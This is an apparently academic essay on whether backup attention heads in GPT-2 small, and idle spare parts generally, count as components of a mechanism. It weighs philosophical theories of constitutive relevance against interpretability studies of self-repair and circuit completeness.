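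But it measures only what a head adds directly to the final score. A rule that required a large direct contribution would leave out the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, and the groups that act before the S-inhibition heads. To include all of these, researchers also have to trace indirect effects, usually by changing one part and observing others, and then backups can interfere again.

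The result also depends on the comparison with "John". The head that added (2, 2) raised the scores of both names by 2 but received a contribution of 0. Backups 10.2 and 11.9, which copy both names, could also receive contributions near zero while raising both names' scores relative to the rest of the model's vocabulary, so a contribution near zero would not show that they were idle.

This measure also cannot justify excluding all eight backups for one shared reason. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name, so it arguably already counts as a component if a component only has to affect the output. Requiring components to help produce the right name would exclude it, but would also exclude the two negative name movers, which are active in the intact model.

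## How the answer depends on the behaviour and conditions chosen

People who disagree about whether a backup is a component may be explaining different things. A full description of a behaviour includes the conditions under which it occurs. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* quotes Craver's remark that nerve impulses occur under "a given range of precipitating conditions", such as a range of voltages in the cell body. For an engine with a spare carburettor, the range might cover only normal running or might also include a clogged carburettor.

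### Three descriptions of the toy system

In the toy system, the primary P passes on the input x, the backup B supplies whatever P fails to deliver, N does nothing, and the output Y is their sum. Someone could ask for an explanation of any of these:

- **Single run:** Y is 1 on this run, when x is 1.
- **Intact running:** Y follows x while every part works.
- **Surviving a loss:** Y would still follow x if the system lost any one of P, B and N.

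On the single run, P delivers the whole output, and B and N deliver nothing. Intact running also includes runs where x is 0, and P delivers nothing on those. P still belongs to the mechanism because its output changes with the input, whereas B's output is 0 for both inputs.

The system has the ability to survive a loss even while all its parts work. To find the components of the mechanism for surviving a loss, we can delete one part and check whether the rest could survive losing another. If we delete either P or B, losing the other would take Y to 0. If we delete N, the system could still survive losing either P or B. So P and B are both components of this mechanism, and N is not.

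B's status therefore changes with the description, although the system stays the same. It can also change when nothing is damaged. Suppose x can also be 2, but P can never deliver more than 1. When x is 2, B supplies the other 1, and deleting B reduces Y from 2 to 1. B is then a working part of the intact system, though it is idle under light loads.

### What the experiments show

The revised test from Craver and colleagues involves blocking a part, stimulating it and recording from it. The table gives the results for the intact toy system, with x again limited to 0 and 1.

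| Part | Blocked while x = 1 | Forced to 1 while x = 0 | Recorded as x goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Y stays at 1 | Y rises to 1 | P rises to 1 |
| B | Y stays at 1 | Y rises to 1 | B stays at 0 |
| N | Y stays at 1 | Y rises to 1 | N stays at 0 |

B passes the stimulation test but fails the other two. It also passes the stimulation test when x is 1, because forcing B then raises Y to 2. N has the same record, so passing the stimulation test is not evidence that B is a backup. The result also fails the requirement that stimulated activity resemble activity in an ordinary run, because B never reaches 1 while the system is intact.

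P fails the blocking test, so the experiments don't confirm that P is a component either. If B were disabled, blocking P would take Y to 0, and the experiments would confirm that P is a component. Similarly, B passes all three experiments if P is disabled.

A part can fail the test and still be a component, but B is unlike both of the components that Craver and colleagues expect the test to miss. The bicycle's bottom bracket is needed and the kidney is working, whereas an idle B is neither. Those cases therefore give little reason to think that B is a component too.

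Craver and colleagues also allow other kinds of evidence, including structural facts such as whether two neurons connect. Structure distinguishes B from N, because only B receives x and the output of P. But it doesn't settle whether B belongs to the mechanism, because the dispute is about whether an unused connection is enough for membership.

Craver's original 2007 test leaves both B and N undecided, because forcing either one changes Y but changing x changes neither. If only removals counted, neither would show an effect in either direction, and the test would count both as irrelevant.

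The experiments also have to cover the same conditions. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system in which one part responds to the input only in one background setting, and affects the output only in two others. An experimenter who ran each experiment in a setting where it showed an effect would conclude that the part was a component, yet the input could never affect the output through it. Someone could make the same mistake with B by forcing B on in the intact system, recording B's response to x after removing P, and treating the combined results as evidence about how the intact system works.

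### Connections that carry nothing

B is causally between x and the sum on the path reading, but not on the process reading. There is a path through B because B's rule includes x and B's output goes into the sum. In the intact system, however, P cancels the effect of x on B, so the path can be detected only by holding P fixed.

Baumgartner and Casini recommend testing whether influence can run along a route by changing the input while holding the other route at its earlier value. In the toy system, raising x to 1 while holding P at 0 makes both B and Y rise to 1. The test detects a route through B, although only P takes part in the productive process when the system runs undisturbed.

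Kistler objects that causal betweenness works only for simple chains, while mechanisms often have parallel and redundant activities. In *C. elegans*, for example, at least six types of neuron respond in parallel to a harsh touch. The objection is a little unfair to Craver and colleagues, who allow a process to branch and rejoin. But they give no rule for deciding when an unused branch belongs to the mechanism, and the case of B requires one.

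### Parts needed on a particular occasion

In *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, Couch objects that Craver's test provides evidence that a part is relevant without explaining what relevance is. He bases his own explanation on J. L. Mackie's theory of causes. Suppose a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit was not enough by itself, since a fire also needs oxygen and something to burn. Together these conditions were enough, but the others would not have been enough without the short circuit. The combination was not necessary, however, because a fallen lantern could have started a fire instead.

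Couch likewise defines a component as a necessary member of a set of parts that together are sufficient for the phenomenon. In his example, a structure has four parts but needs only three of them for what it does on a given occasion. Those three are components, and the fourth is irrelevant.

Couch adds to this definition that a part must be needed on the particular occasion, given what actually happened. If flipping a switch turns on a light, the flip was necessary in that sequence, even though feeding current directly into the wires would also have lit the bulb. In an intact run of the toy system, the actual sequence goes through P. B is unneeded, like the fourth part, so it is not a component, although the definition seemed earlier to favour including it.

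Couch gives the same reply to the objection that a second kidney could take over from the first. The reply depends heavily on his narrow choice of phenomenon, which is the filtering of a particular quantity of blood *by that kidney*. The kidney is bound to be necessary for its own share of the work, just as P is necessary for whatever P delivers, even though Y would be 1 without P.

Couch's account includes B in the mechanism if the phenomenon is surviving a loss. He holds that a capacity is present at the same time as the mechanism that realises it. The toy system has the capacity to survive a loss before it loses anything, and that capacity requires P, B and the adding step. B can therefore be a component while idle, but only of the mechanism for that capacity.

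### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini begin with the problem that undermined Craver's original test, which is that nobody can change a whole without also changing at least one of its parts. Their No De-Coupling theory turns this into a definition. A part is a component if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

1. The activities in the set lie within the space and time that the phenomenon occupies.
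2. Every cause that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set.
3. No member is superfluous, so removing any member from the set would break the second condition.
4. The second condition still holds however many further causes researchers consider.

Nobody can check every possible cause, so researchers can only infer that the last condition holds after repeated attempts to break it have failed.

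Baumgartner and Casini count both kidneys as components, though "possibly not both in the same set". They don't say whether an idle spare is a component, so we have to work it out. We take the phenomenon to be the delivery of Y, and its parts to be the contributions of P, B and N. If x is the only cause we consider, every change in Y comes with a change in P, so P forms a set by itself and adding B would be superfluous. B can't form a set by itself, because x changes Y without changing B. Each kidney, however, changes its activity whenever the demand changes, so either could form a set.

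But the theory requires us to consider all further causes. Forcing B to 1 changes Y without changing P, so we must add B to the set. Forcing N to 1 changes Y without changing P or B, so we must add N too. So the theory, taken literally, includes the backup only by a rule that also includes the inert part.

Krickel raises a related worry that earlier theories of this kind could wrongly count a car's windscreen as a component of the mechanism for driving, because a blow from a huge hammer could both stop the car and smash the windscreen. The condition against superfluous members probably excludes the windscreen, since a blow that stops the car also changes some part that drives it. But the condition doesn't exclude N, because forcing N changes no other part.

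A defender of the theory could exclude N by considering only changes in the input and losses of parts. When the behaviour is normal operation with all parts intact, only the input varies, and P is enough. When the behaviour is surviving a loss, the mechanism must also include B, because losing B after P is lost changes Y without changing P. Losing N never changes Y, so the mechanism excludes N. The restriction is sensible, but the theory as stated does not include it.

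The table compares the verdicts on B. The last column gives the verdict on N, which is the same for all three descriptions.

| Theory | B: single run | B: intact running | B: surviving a loss | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability (2007) | Undecided | Undecided | Component | Undecided |
| Causal betweenness, as a possible route | Component | Component | Component | Not a component |
| Causal betweenness, as an actual process | Not a component | Not a component | Component | Not a component |
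| Couch | Not a component | Not a component | Component | Not a component |
| No De-Coupling, limited to inputs and losses | Not a component | Not a component | Component | Not a component |
| No De-Coupling, with every possible cause | Component | Component | Component | Component |

### Whether the dispute disappears

Under all the theories, B is a component of the mechanism for surviving a loss. Most versions that exclude N also exclude B from the mechanism for intact running. Perhaps little disagreement remains, then, once everyone specifies which behaviour they mean.

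This kind of relativity is common in biology. Krickel points out that a nerve impulse has a rate of rise, a peak, a rate of decline and a recovery period, and that different components matter to different aspects. A part can matter to the rise without mattering to the decline. Likewise, one can consistently include B when explaining how the system survives damage and exclude it when explaining how the system works undamaged.

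I think specifying the behaviour and conditions settles much of the dispute, but the theories still give different answers when we hold the description fixed. When the system is running intact, the backup lies on a possible route from input to output but takes no part in the actual process. Specifying the behaviour more carefully won't show which of these facts determines whether the backup belongs to the mechanism.

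Second, if every behaviour and range of conditions is an equally good choice, being a component means very little. "Y rises by 1 when somebody forces N to 1" also describes something the system does, and N is a component of the mechanism for that behaviour, but this does not make N part of how the system copies its input. When someone asks how GPT-2 small picks the right name without specifying conditions, we need a way to decide which conditions the question covers.

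### Which conditions should count

Under Craver's original test, the person asking for the explanation chooses the conditions. But at least three arguments can be made for giving some conditions priority. These arguments are reconstructions, and a network with some of its attention heads ablated is a useful test of each, because such a network may never occur outside an experiment.

The simplest proposal is to consider only the conditions that the system meets in use. Carburettors do clog on the road, so a spare carburettor would be a component of the mechanism. GPT-2 small ordinarily runs with all its heads in place, so a backup head that has no effect unless other heads are ablated would not be a component. It seems reasonable to classify similar arrangements differently when they are exposed to different failures in use.

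The proposal needs a rule for rare failures, since a carburettor that clogs once in twenty years is a doubtful case. Use can also vary without anything breaking. Some sentences might lead a name mover to contribute less than usual, as when P delivers only 0.4. A head that made up the difference would then count as a component even though nothing had been ablated. And if a company removed the name movers to make a model cheaper to run, the ablated network would be the one in use, and the backups would be doing its ordinary work.

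A second proposal is to consider the failures that the system was designed, selected or trained to survive. An engineer fits a spare carburettor because the first might clog, so clogging is especially relevant to explaining the engine. For duplicate genes, the range of relevant failures may be narrower. If evolution kept a duplicate because it smooths out small dips in the amount of a protein, as Kafri and colleagues suggest for some circuits, the range would include those dips but not the complete loss of a gene.

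By this standard, a network whose training never disabled any parts was not trained to survive ablation, so its backups would not be components. The answer is less clear for a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network's activity during training. Dropout typically sets scattered values to zero, whereas the ablation replaces the outputs of three particular heads with averages from other sentences, so even training with dropout might not bring the ablated network into the range.

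The larger problem is that the proposal makes a backup's status as a component depend on the network's training history. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but only one was trained with dropout. They would behave identically on every input and after every ablation, yet a backup might be a component in one and not in the other. That is acceptable in an account of what the backup is *for*, but harder to accept in an account of how the network works now.

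The last proposal is to include the failures an investigator must plan for among the relevant conditions. A researcher who wants to remove a behaviour by ablating the name movers needs to know what the model will do afterwards. The explanation must then cover the ablated network, even if nobody will ever use it, and so it should include the backups. Someone who only wants to predict which name the intact model will choose can leave them out.

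This fits Craver's test well, and it limits the search for further backups. A researcher who plans to ablate only the name movers has to include the heads that compensate for that loss, but not the heads that would matter only if the backups also failed. However, this makes the same head a component for one investigator and not for another. The proposal determines which conditions each should consider, but it gives neither range priority.

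When a question about how a system does something doesn't specify the conditions, the best default is the conditions in which the system is used. These don't depend on the system's history or on who is asking. If the question is about damage, the answer should specify which damage it covers. Wang and colleagues identified the eight backup heads by ablating the name movers, so their experiment directly supports including the backup heads in an explanation of how GPT-2 small keeps working after that ablation. Including them in an explanation of the intact model requires evidence of what they do while the name movers are working.

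## How idle backups are and what sets them working

Whether GPT-2 small's eight backup heads belong to the intact model's mechanism depends partly on what they do while the name movers are working, and partly on what makes them do more when name movers are removed. The case for including them is stronger if they already share the work than if they sit idle. The case for a separate mechanism of robustness is stronger if the network contains something that detects the removal and activates the backups.

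### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied compensation in a larger model doing a different task. The model was a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and the task was to complete 1,209 factual prompts. For example, the model should complete "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball".

For each layer, they measured in two ways how much its attention heads mattered to the model's top-ranked word. The first was the layer's direct contribution to that word's score in the intact model, calculated as in direct logit attribution. The second was the fall in the score when they ablated the layer. The score should fall by at least the direct contribution, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. On most prompts and in most layers, it fell by less than that.

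To find out why, they ablated one layer and recalculated the direct contribution of every later layer. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more, while the contributions of other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. For ablations in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score.

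Two changes produced that recovery. Some attention layers raised the word's score more than before, and some blocks of neurons that had lowered the score in the intact model now lowered it less. The balance between the two shifted with depth. The response was most regular at layer 23, where the size of the ablated layer's contribution accounted for 92% of the variation. But almost all of that response came from neurons lowering the score less, so spare attention heads contributed very little to the most predictable compensation in the model.

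McGrath and colleagues' results show that a model can give the same answer after an ablation even when no backup takes over. They studied whole layers, so their results don't show whether any single head was idle beforehand.

### Repair without a spare

Suppose a later part of a network subtracts 0.7 from the output for every 1 that an earlier part adds. Removing the earlier part lowers the output by only 0.3 for every 1 it added, because the subtraction stops too. If the later part cancelled the earlier one completely, removing the earlier part would not change the output. An experimenter who measured only the output would see the same result as with a perfect backup, although no other part had taken over the removed part's function.

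*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. When earlier parts of the model are already predicting a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 lowers its score by less.

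This partly explains why the negative name movers became less negative when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. It doesn't obviously explain why head 10.7 went on to promote the right name, since a head with nothing to suppress should contribute about zero. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contributions rose after the ablation, head 10.7 was repeatedly in the top eight.

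Partial cancellation may be common in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the next, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). In five of the seven model families they studied, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. They then scaled one layer's output before the next layer read it. The next layer opposed the output more when they doubled it and less when they reduced it. When they removed the output completely, some of the following layers wrote in the same direction as the missing output instead.

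That last result looks like a backup starting to work, but Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a layer's output puts a network into states that don't occur in ordinary use. They also say the support may have a different cause from the opposition. They establish more firmly that the response to a change in the earlier layer is continuous with what the next layer does all the time.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found neurons that normally erase part of an answer and erase less of it after an ablation. They also identified another source of recovery, the normalisation step that rescales the running total. This rescaling needs no change in any head or neuron. As a simplified example, suppose the running total has two numbers. The first favours "Mary" over "John", and the second has nothing to do with the names. Normalisation divides both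 by the length of the total.

- In the intact model, the total is (16, 12). Its length is √(16² + 12²) = 20, so the preference for "Mary" is 16/20 = 0.8.
- Ablating a head that had added (7, 0) leaves (9, 12). Its length is 15, so the preference is 9/15 = 0.6.
- If the model had still divided by 20, the preference would have been 9/20 = 0.45.

Rescaling therefore offsets 0.15 of what would otherwise have been a loss of 0.35. It does this by amplifying everything left in the total, including material unrelated to names. Normalisation happens every time the model runs, so it is not dormant, and it is hard to identify any part as the backup.

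The parts that suppress an answer are also active in the intact model. If they belong to its mechanism, it is because of what they do in the intact model, and their contribution to repair is a consequence of that role.

### Why networks repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads, since a network that keeps losing parts during training performs better if it spreads its work across them. McGrath and colleagues say that they disprove this, because their model was trained without dropout or any similar technique. Their result shows that a network can acquire self-repair without dropout, but dropout may still have influenced GPT-2 small, whose design includes it.

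The finding makes self-repair more puzzling. McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use, so it seems to waste parameters. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network, producing a "natural dropout" that favors networks able to tolerate such damage. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has separate directions for, as a possible alternative, but they tested neither idea.

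Patrawala and colleagues later found layers correcting their neighbours in five model families but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi, and they tentatively link this difference to the dropout in both designs. If one layer relies on the next to cancel part of its output, randomly switching off some of the next layer's activity leaves the unwanted part in place. Dropout might then encourage backups while discouraging mutual correction, so different models could repair themselves for different reasons. But GPT-2 and Phi differ from the other five families in many other ways.

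Networks do at least learn the correction between layers. Patrawala and colleagues studied OLMo 7B, whose developers released versions from throughout its training. They found no consistent pattern 5% of the way through, but one had begun to appear by 21% and then strengthened.

A network can also learn to tolerate damage that was absent from its training. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers to continue number sequences, using only clean examples. The models often continued a sequence correctly even after the experimenters replaced some of its numbers. Ablating up to all eight heads in a single layer had little effect, on average, on how well the models handled these altered sequences. Garg and Beck treat recovery from a damaged input as a separate problem from recovery after losing an internal part, so their result supports the general claim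 that networks can learn such tolerance more than it supports any particular account of backup heads.

If self-repair is a by-product of how networks learn, we can't say that training selected the backup heads for their ability to replace name movers. That weakens any argument that counts them as components because of their purpose, but it doesn't settle what they do.

### Measuring growth in importance

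The score that Gong and colleagues use to find backups is the growth in a head's ablation effect once the name movers are gone. For a candidate head u and a set S of primary components, it is

growth(u) = M(z_S − z_S,u) − M(z_0 − z_u).

Each z is the list of scores that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary. The subscripts show what the experimenters have ablated, with 0 for nothing. M measures the size of a change v in those scores:

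M(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)².

pᵢ is the intact model's probability for word i, and v̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. M is therefore the variance of the change. Suppose there are only two words, each with probability 0.5. If an ablation lowers one score by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, M is 1. If it lowers both by 2, M is 0, because the difference between the scores hasn't changed. Gong and colleagues average M over their prompts, and they can compute it without specifying which answer is right.

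In the toy system, we can use the squared change in Y instead. Ablating the backup B changes Y by 0 while the primary component P works and by 1 once P is gone, so B scores 1. The inert part N scores 0. But B also scores 1 if P and B each deliver half of the output and either can deliver all of it alone, because ablating B has no effect while P can take over and a full effect once P is gone. The score therefore detects parts that cover for a loss, whether or not they were idle before it.

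The score also combines several kinds of dependence. A backup might respond to the loss of one particular name mover, or only to the loss of two together. With three name movers, there are seven such combinations. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's ablation effect equals the sum of all seven interactions, so the interactions don't have to be measured separately. But the sum doesn't show which name movers a head compensates for, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

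This score recovered the eight published backups at 0.941, against 0.665 for the best standard method on the intact model. Measuring heads only after the loss, without subtracting their earlier importance, gave 0.758, so both measurements are needed to separate heads that become important from those that already were. Even so, only four of the published backups were among the method's top eight.

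Removing other groups from the published circuit first did not have the same effect as removing the name movers, and neither did removing the matched random sets. Gong and colleagues measured a recovery of 0.688 after removing the S-inhibition heads, 0.359 after removing the induction heads and 0.40 after removing the random sets.

Rescaling can't explain most of the backups' response. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their values in the intact model, the backups retained 81% of their growth in importance. Fixing the divisors also reduced the apparent growth of the other heads, which improved recovery to 0.983.

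### What the backups do beforehand

Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after they ablated the name movers.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

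The backups' contribution roughly triples, which is good evidence that they take over from the name movers. But they already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, more than a fifth of its whole logit difference. Spread over eight heads, that is about 0.07 per backup, compared with 0.84 per name mover. The total may also include larger contributions that partly cancel, since head 11.2 favours the wrong name in the intact model.

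Head 10.6, a typical backup, contributes 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the ablation. Even before the ablation, it directs 29% of its attention from the last word to the right name. The backups contribute little in the intact model, but they already direct an average of 19% of their attention there, compared with 3% for other heads.

The backups' activity also varies with that of the name movers. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output size tracked the name movers' output size in the intact model. This ranking scored 0.93 at recovering the published backups, nearly as good as the growth score, which requires an ablation. Some of this success comes from position, because all eight backups and the name movers are in the last three layers. When the researchers compared only heads in those layers, the ranking's score fell to 0.776, while the growth score stayed at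 0.909.

This is compatible with the proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look like an irrelevant part, because the proof covers measurements of single parts, while this method compares parts with each other. The method would fail on B in the intact toy system, because B stays at 0 and has no activity to compare. It works in GPT-2 small because the backups there are not perfectly dormant.

On the view that a component must contribute to the behaviour in normal running, the eight backups as a group therefore have a reasonable but modest claim to belong to the mechanism. Nearly every head adds something to the score, so a defender of this view has to say how small a contribution can be and still count, a question that doesn't arise in the toy system.

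### Whether anything switches them on

A spare carburettor that came on only after a complete failure would need a switch. McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with an equation that has such a switch, in which the backup stays at 0 if the primary is exactly right and otherwise delivers the full output. If the primary fell to 0.4, the total would rise to 1.4. B in the toy system instead matches its output to the shortfall, supplying 0.6 and keeping the total at 1.

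The backups in GPT-2 small also respond gradually. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps and measured the average size of the backups' output, scaled so that its value in the intact model was 1. They also measured how much of the logit difference the model lost when they then ablated a backup.

| Share of name movers' output removed | Size of backups' output | Loss from ablating a backup |
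|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.04 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.11 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.15 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise almost linearly, with no sign of a threshold, although averages could hide switches in individual heads or sentences. The size of the backups' output grew by only 15%, far less than their direct contribution to the answer, while the output of matched random heads stayed nearly the same size. Most of the change therefore seems to be in the content of the backups' output rather than its size.

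A head can respond only to the loss of heads in earlier layers, because heads in the same layer read the running total before any of them has added to it. Two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, are in layer 9, and the third, 10.0, is in layer 10. Ablating them therefore cannot change the output of backups 9.0 and 9.7, which are also in layer 9. Those two backups can become more important only because normalisation amplifies their output or because later parts respond to it differently. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not to that of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three.

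Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are therefore like the yeast proteins that cover for a missing partner at their ordinary level. Nothing restrains them before the loss or activates them after it. The other six heads can respond, and if removing the name movers raises their contribution, then the name movers' output was holding it down, directly or through other parts. This resembles the way P restrains B. It is still unclear what these six heads respond to. McGrath and colleagues leave the same question open for Chinchilla, and none of these experiments identifies a separate part that detects the loss.

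To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but froze the backups at their intact outputs. Freezing them reduced the logit difference by 0.57. The backups had also contributed 0.57 before the ablation, but that is a coincidence. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 would not have changed anyway, so the whole loss must come from freezing the other six. The loss is smaller than the 1.11 rise in the group's direct contribution, presumably because other parts of the model react when the backups can't.

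Many heads besides the eight published backups take part in the repair. Freezing the eight heads whose activity most closely tracked that of the name movers caused a loss of 1.97, although only three of them were published backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a standard attribution method caused a loss of 1.36, and none of those was a published backup. Gong and colleagues caution that a larger loss doesn't mean a set of heads matches the missing branch better. Still, these losses make it hard to say which heads would belong to a special robustness mechanism. The response is real, but it runs through heads that also have other functions, and it has no known trigger.

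### Other behaviours

The name movers are only one case, and researchers identified the eight published backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore tested their score against a measure of repair that doesn't depend on the published list. They ablated a set of primary components, held one other head's output at its value before the ablation, and recorded how much further the model's performance fell. A large further fall meant that the head's response to the ablation had provided some of the repair.

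The twelve tests covered four groups of heads: name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. The rankings of heads by growth score and by measured repair agreed weakly, with a positive correlation in eleven of the tests. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation averaged 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201. A head that becomes more important after a loss is therefore only slightly more likely to be one whose response repairs it. The clear way in which backups take over from name movers may be unusual.

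Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup and didn't find one in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They studied how models complete sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. In each of four models, including GPT-2 small, they found a circuit of connections that reproduced at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. They then removed that circuit and searched the rest of the network for another.

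Punzo and colleagues scored replacement circuits on a scale where 1 means that a circuit restores the whole difference. The best replacement in any model scored 0.0004. When they removed just the 20 most important connections, the best replacements scored between 0.016 and 0.056. They conclude that there is no strong compact backup under their method, though this doesn't rule out redundancy spread widely across a network or a backup that a different objective might reveal.

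This is a harder test than ablating the name movers. The circuits were large, with up to about 13% of a model's connections, and their most important parts included the first block of neurons, which prepares information for later ones. A backup cannot compensate for a missing part if its own inputs are also missing. The backup name movers, for example, would fail if an experimenter also removed the earlier heads that determine which name they copy. The result counts against a complete second circuit for the behaviour, but an individual step could still have a backup.

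### What replaces the missing output

The null result may also depend on what Punzo and colleagues put in place of the connections they removed. In their tests, a connection outside the chosen circuit carries information from the opposite sentence, so when the right answer is a person, it carries the signal for a thing. A backup that can make up for a missing signal may be unable to counteract a wrong one.

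The toy system shows how much this can matter. Suppose x is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so P's average output is 0.5. The table gives Y after three kinds of ablation of P, with B able to respond.

| What replaces P's output | Y when x = 1 | Y when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 |
| Its average, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its output for the other value of x | 1 | 1 |

When the replacement is zeros, Y follows x perfectly. With averages, the difference between the two outputs is half what it should be, and with outputs from the opposite input, it disappears. B follows the same rule in all three cases, adding what is missing but unable to subtract any excess. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the backup is perfect, partial or useless, depending only on the replacement.

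The choice of replacement value makes less difference to the name movers' backups. When Gong and colleagues repeated their search with zeros, averages, outputs from other prompts and random values with a realistic spread, recovery of the published backups stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. But ranking heads by a single ablation in the intact model gave 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages. Using zeros therefore accounts for part of the backups' apparent invisibility in the intact model.

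McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts. On average this removed the layer's direct contribution, but the effect varied considerably between replacements. A claim that a network has repaired itself by a certain percentage should therefore specify both which part was replaced and what replaced it.

### The same weights before and after

Ablation overrides a head's output during a run but leaves the network's weights unchanged. McGrath and colleagues formally represent this by replacing the ablated part's rule with a constant and keeping every other rule. A backup head's response to the ablation was therefore fixed by the end of training, just as B's rule was fixed before anyone removed P. Because the other rules stay the same, an ablated network raises no serious problem of modularity. In the mice without a sodium channel gene, by contrast,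 the Purkinje cells changed one of their rules.

Information can still take a different route after an ablation. Where an attention head attends depends on the running total, so an ablation may lead a later head to attend to another word even though the head's weights haven't changed. Wang and colleagues warned that researchers find a different structure after an ablation, and we can take this to mean a different pattern of activity among the same parts.

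Backups could already respond before the experimenter damaged the model, so they can't be excluded from the intact mechanism on the grounds that the damage created them. Anyone who excludes a backup has to argue instead that it contributes too little while the primary component works.

But unchanged weights don't make the backup a component. The same weights also determine how every other head responds to every possible ablation, so a rule that admitted any fixed response would again include the whole network. A defender of inclusion still needs to explain why this particular response matters to how the intact model works. The argument doesn't support including heads 9.0 and 9.7, because their output doesn't respond to the loss of the name movers. The case for including them rests on what they add while the name movers are working.

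## What it means to call a circuit complete

Researchers usually want to call the circuits they publish complete, but whether a circuit is complete may depend on how they treat backup components. Wang and colleagues defined "complete" precisely, though several later papers use the word differently.

### Three criteria

In the notation of Wang and colleagues, M is the full model and C is the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is ablated, and C \ K is what remains of C after the removal of a set of parts K. They judge a circuit by three criteria:

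1. C is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
2. C is complete if |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of parts in C.
3. C is minimal if, for every part v in C, some set K of other parts in C makes |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| large.

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model. It is complete if the two still behave alike after the same components are removed from both. It is minimal if removing each component changes the circuit's behavior, either with the rest of the circuit intact or after some other components are removed.

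In the toy system with x = 1, F is simply the output Y when only the listed parts are running:

| Parts running | Y |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| P | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| P and B | 1 |

Adding N to any row leaves Y the same, so the full system also gives 1.

The circuit {P} is faithful because it gives 1, as the full system does. But it isn't complete, because when K = {P}, the circuit has nothing left and gives 0, while the full system still has B and gives 1. The circuit {P, B} is complete because it matches the full system whether K is empty, {P}, {B} or {P, B}.

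B passes the minimality test only because K, the set of components removed first, may contain P. If K is empty, removing B from the circuit {P, B} leaves Y at 1, so B scores 0. If K = {P}, removing B as well changes Y from 1 to 0, so B scores 1. Likewise, P passes only when K = {B}. N scores 0 for every K, so a circuit that included N would fail the test.

{P, B} is therefore the only circuit that meets all three criteria. This matches the inclusive view, but it is true by definition, because the criteria require a circuit to behave like the model after damage and count a part as a component for what it does then. Someone who denies that an idle spare is a component can accept every number above and still reject the definition.

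Forbidding removals would not be enough to repair the definition. If the removed set K always had to be empty, completeness would be the same as faithfulness, and {P} would meet all three criteria. But so would {B}, although the backup B does nothing in the intact system, because running {B} alone means ablating P, which turns B on. A search that pruned whole components one at a time could even end with the wrong circuit. If it removed P first, B would take over and the output would not change, so the search would discard P and then have to keep B.

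### Testing every set

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 possible sets K. For each set, a researcher has to measure both the circuit and the model. At one second per measurement, the whole test would take more than four years, and every extra head would double the time.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample of sets. They tried ten random sets, then each whole group of heads, such as the name movers. They also built ten sets one head at a time, always choosing the head that made the mismatch worse. The random sets and whole groups gave small mismatches, but the sets built one head at a time gave mismatches of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Most of these ten sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the sets had in common.

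The published circuit is not complete by the definition, which covers every set K of removed heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails the hardest tests, where it does about as badly as the smaller circuit without the backups. It does much better than the smaller circuit when a whole group of heads is removed. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that the 26 heads respond roughly as the full model does to the loss of any one group.

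Minimality is much easier to establish than completeness. Proving completeness would require checking every set, and one set that fails is enough to refute it, whereas minimality requires only one suitable set for each head. Wang and colleagues found such a set for each of the 26 heads, though some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1%. Their method is therefore better at justifying the heads included in the circuit than at showing that none is missing.

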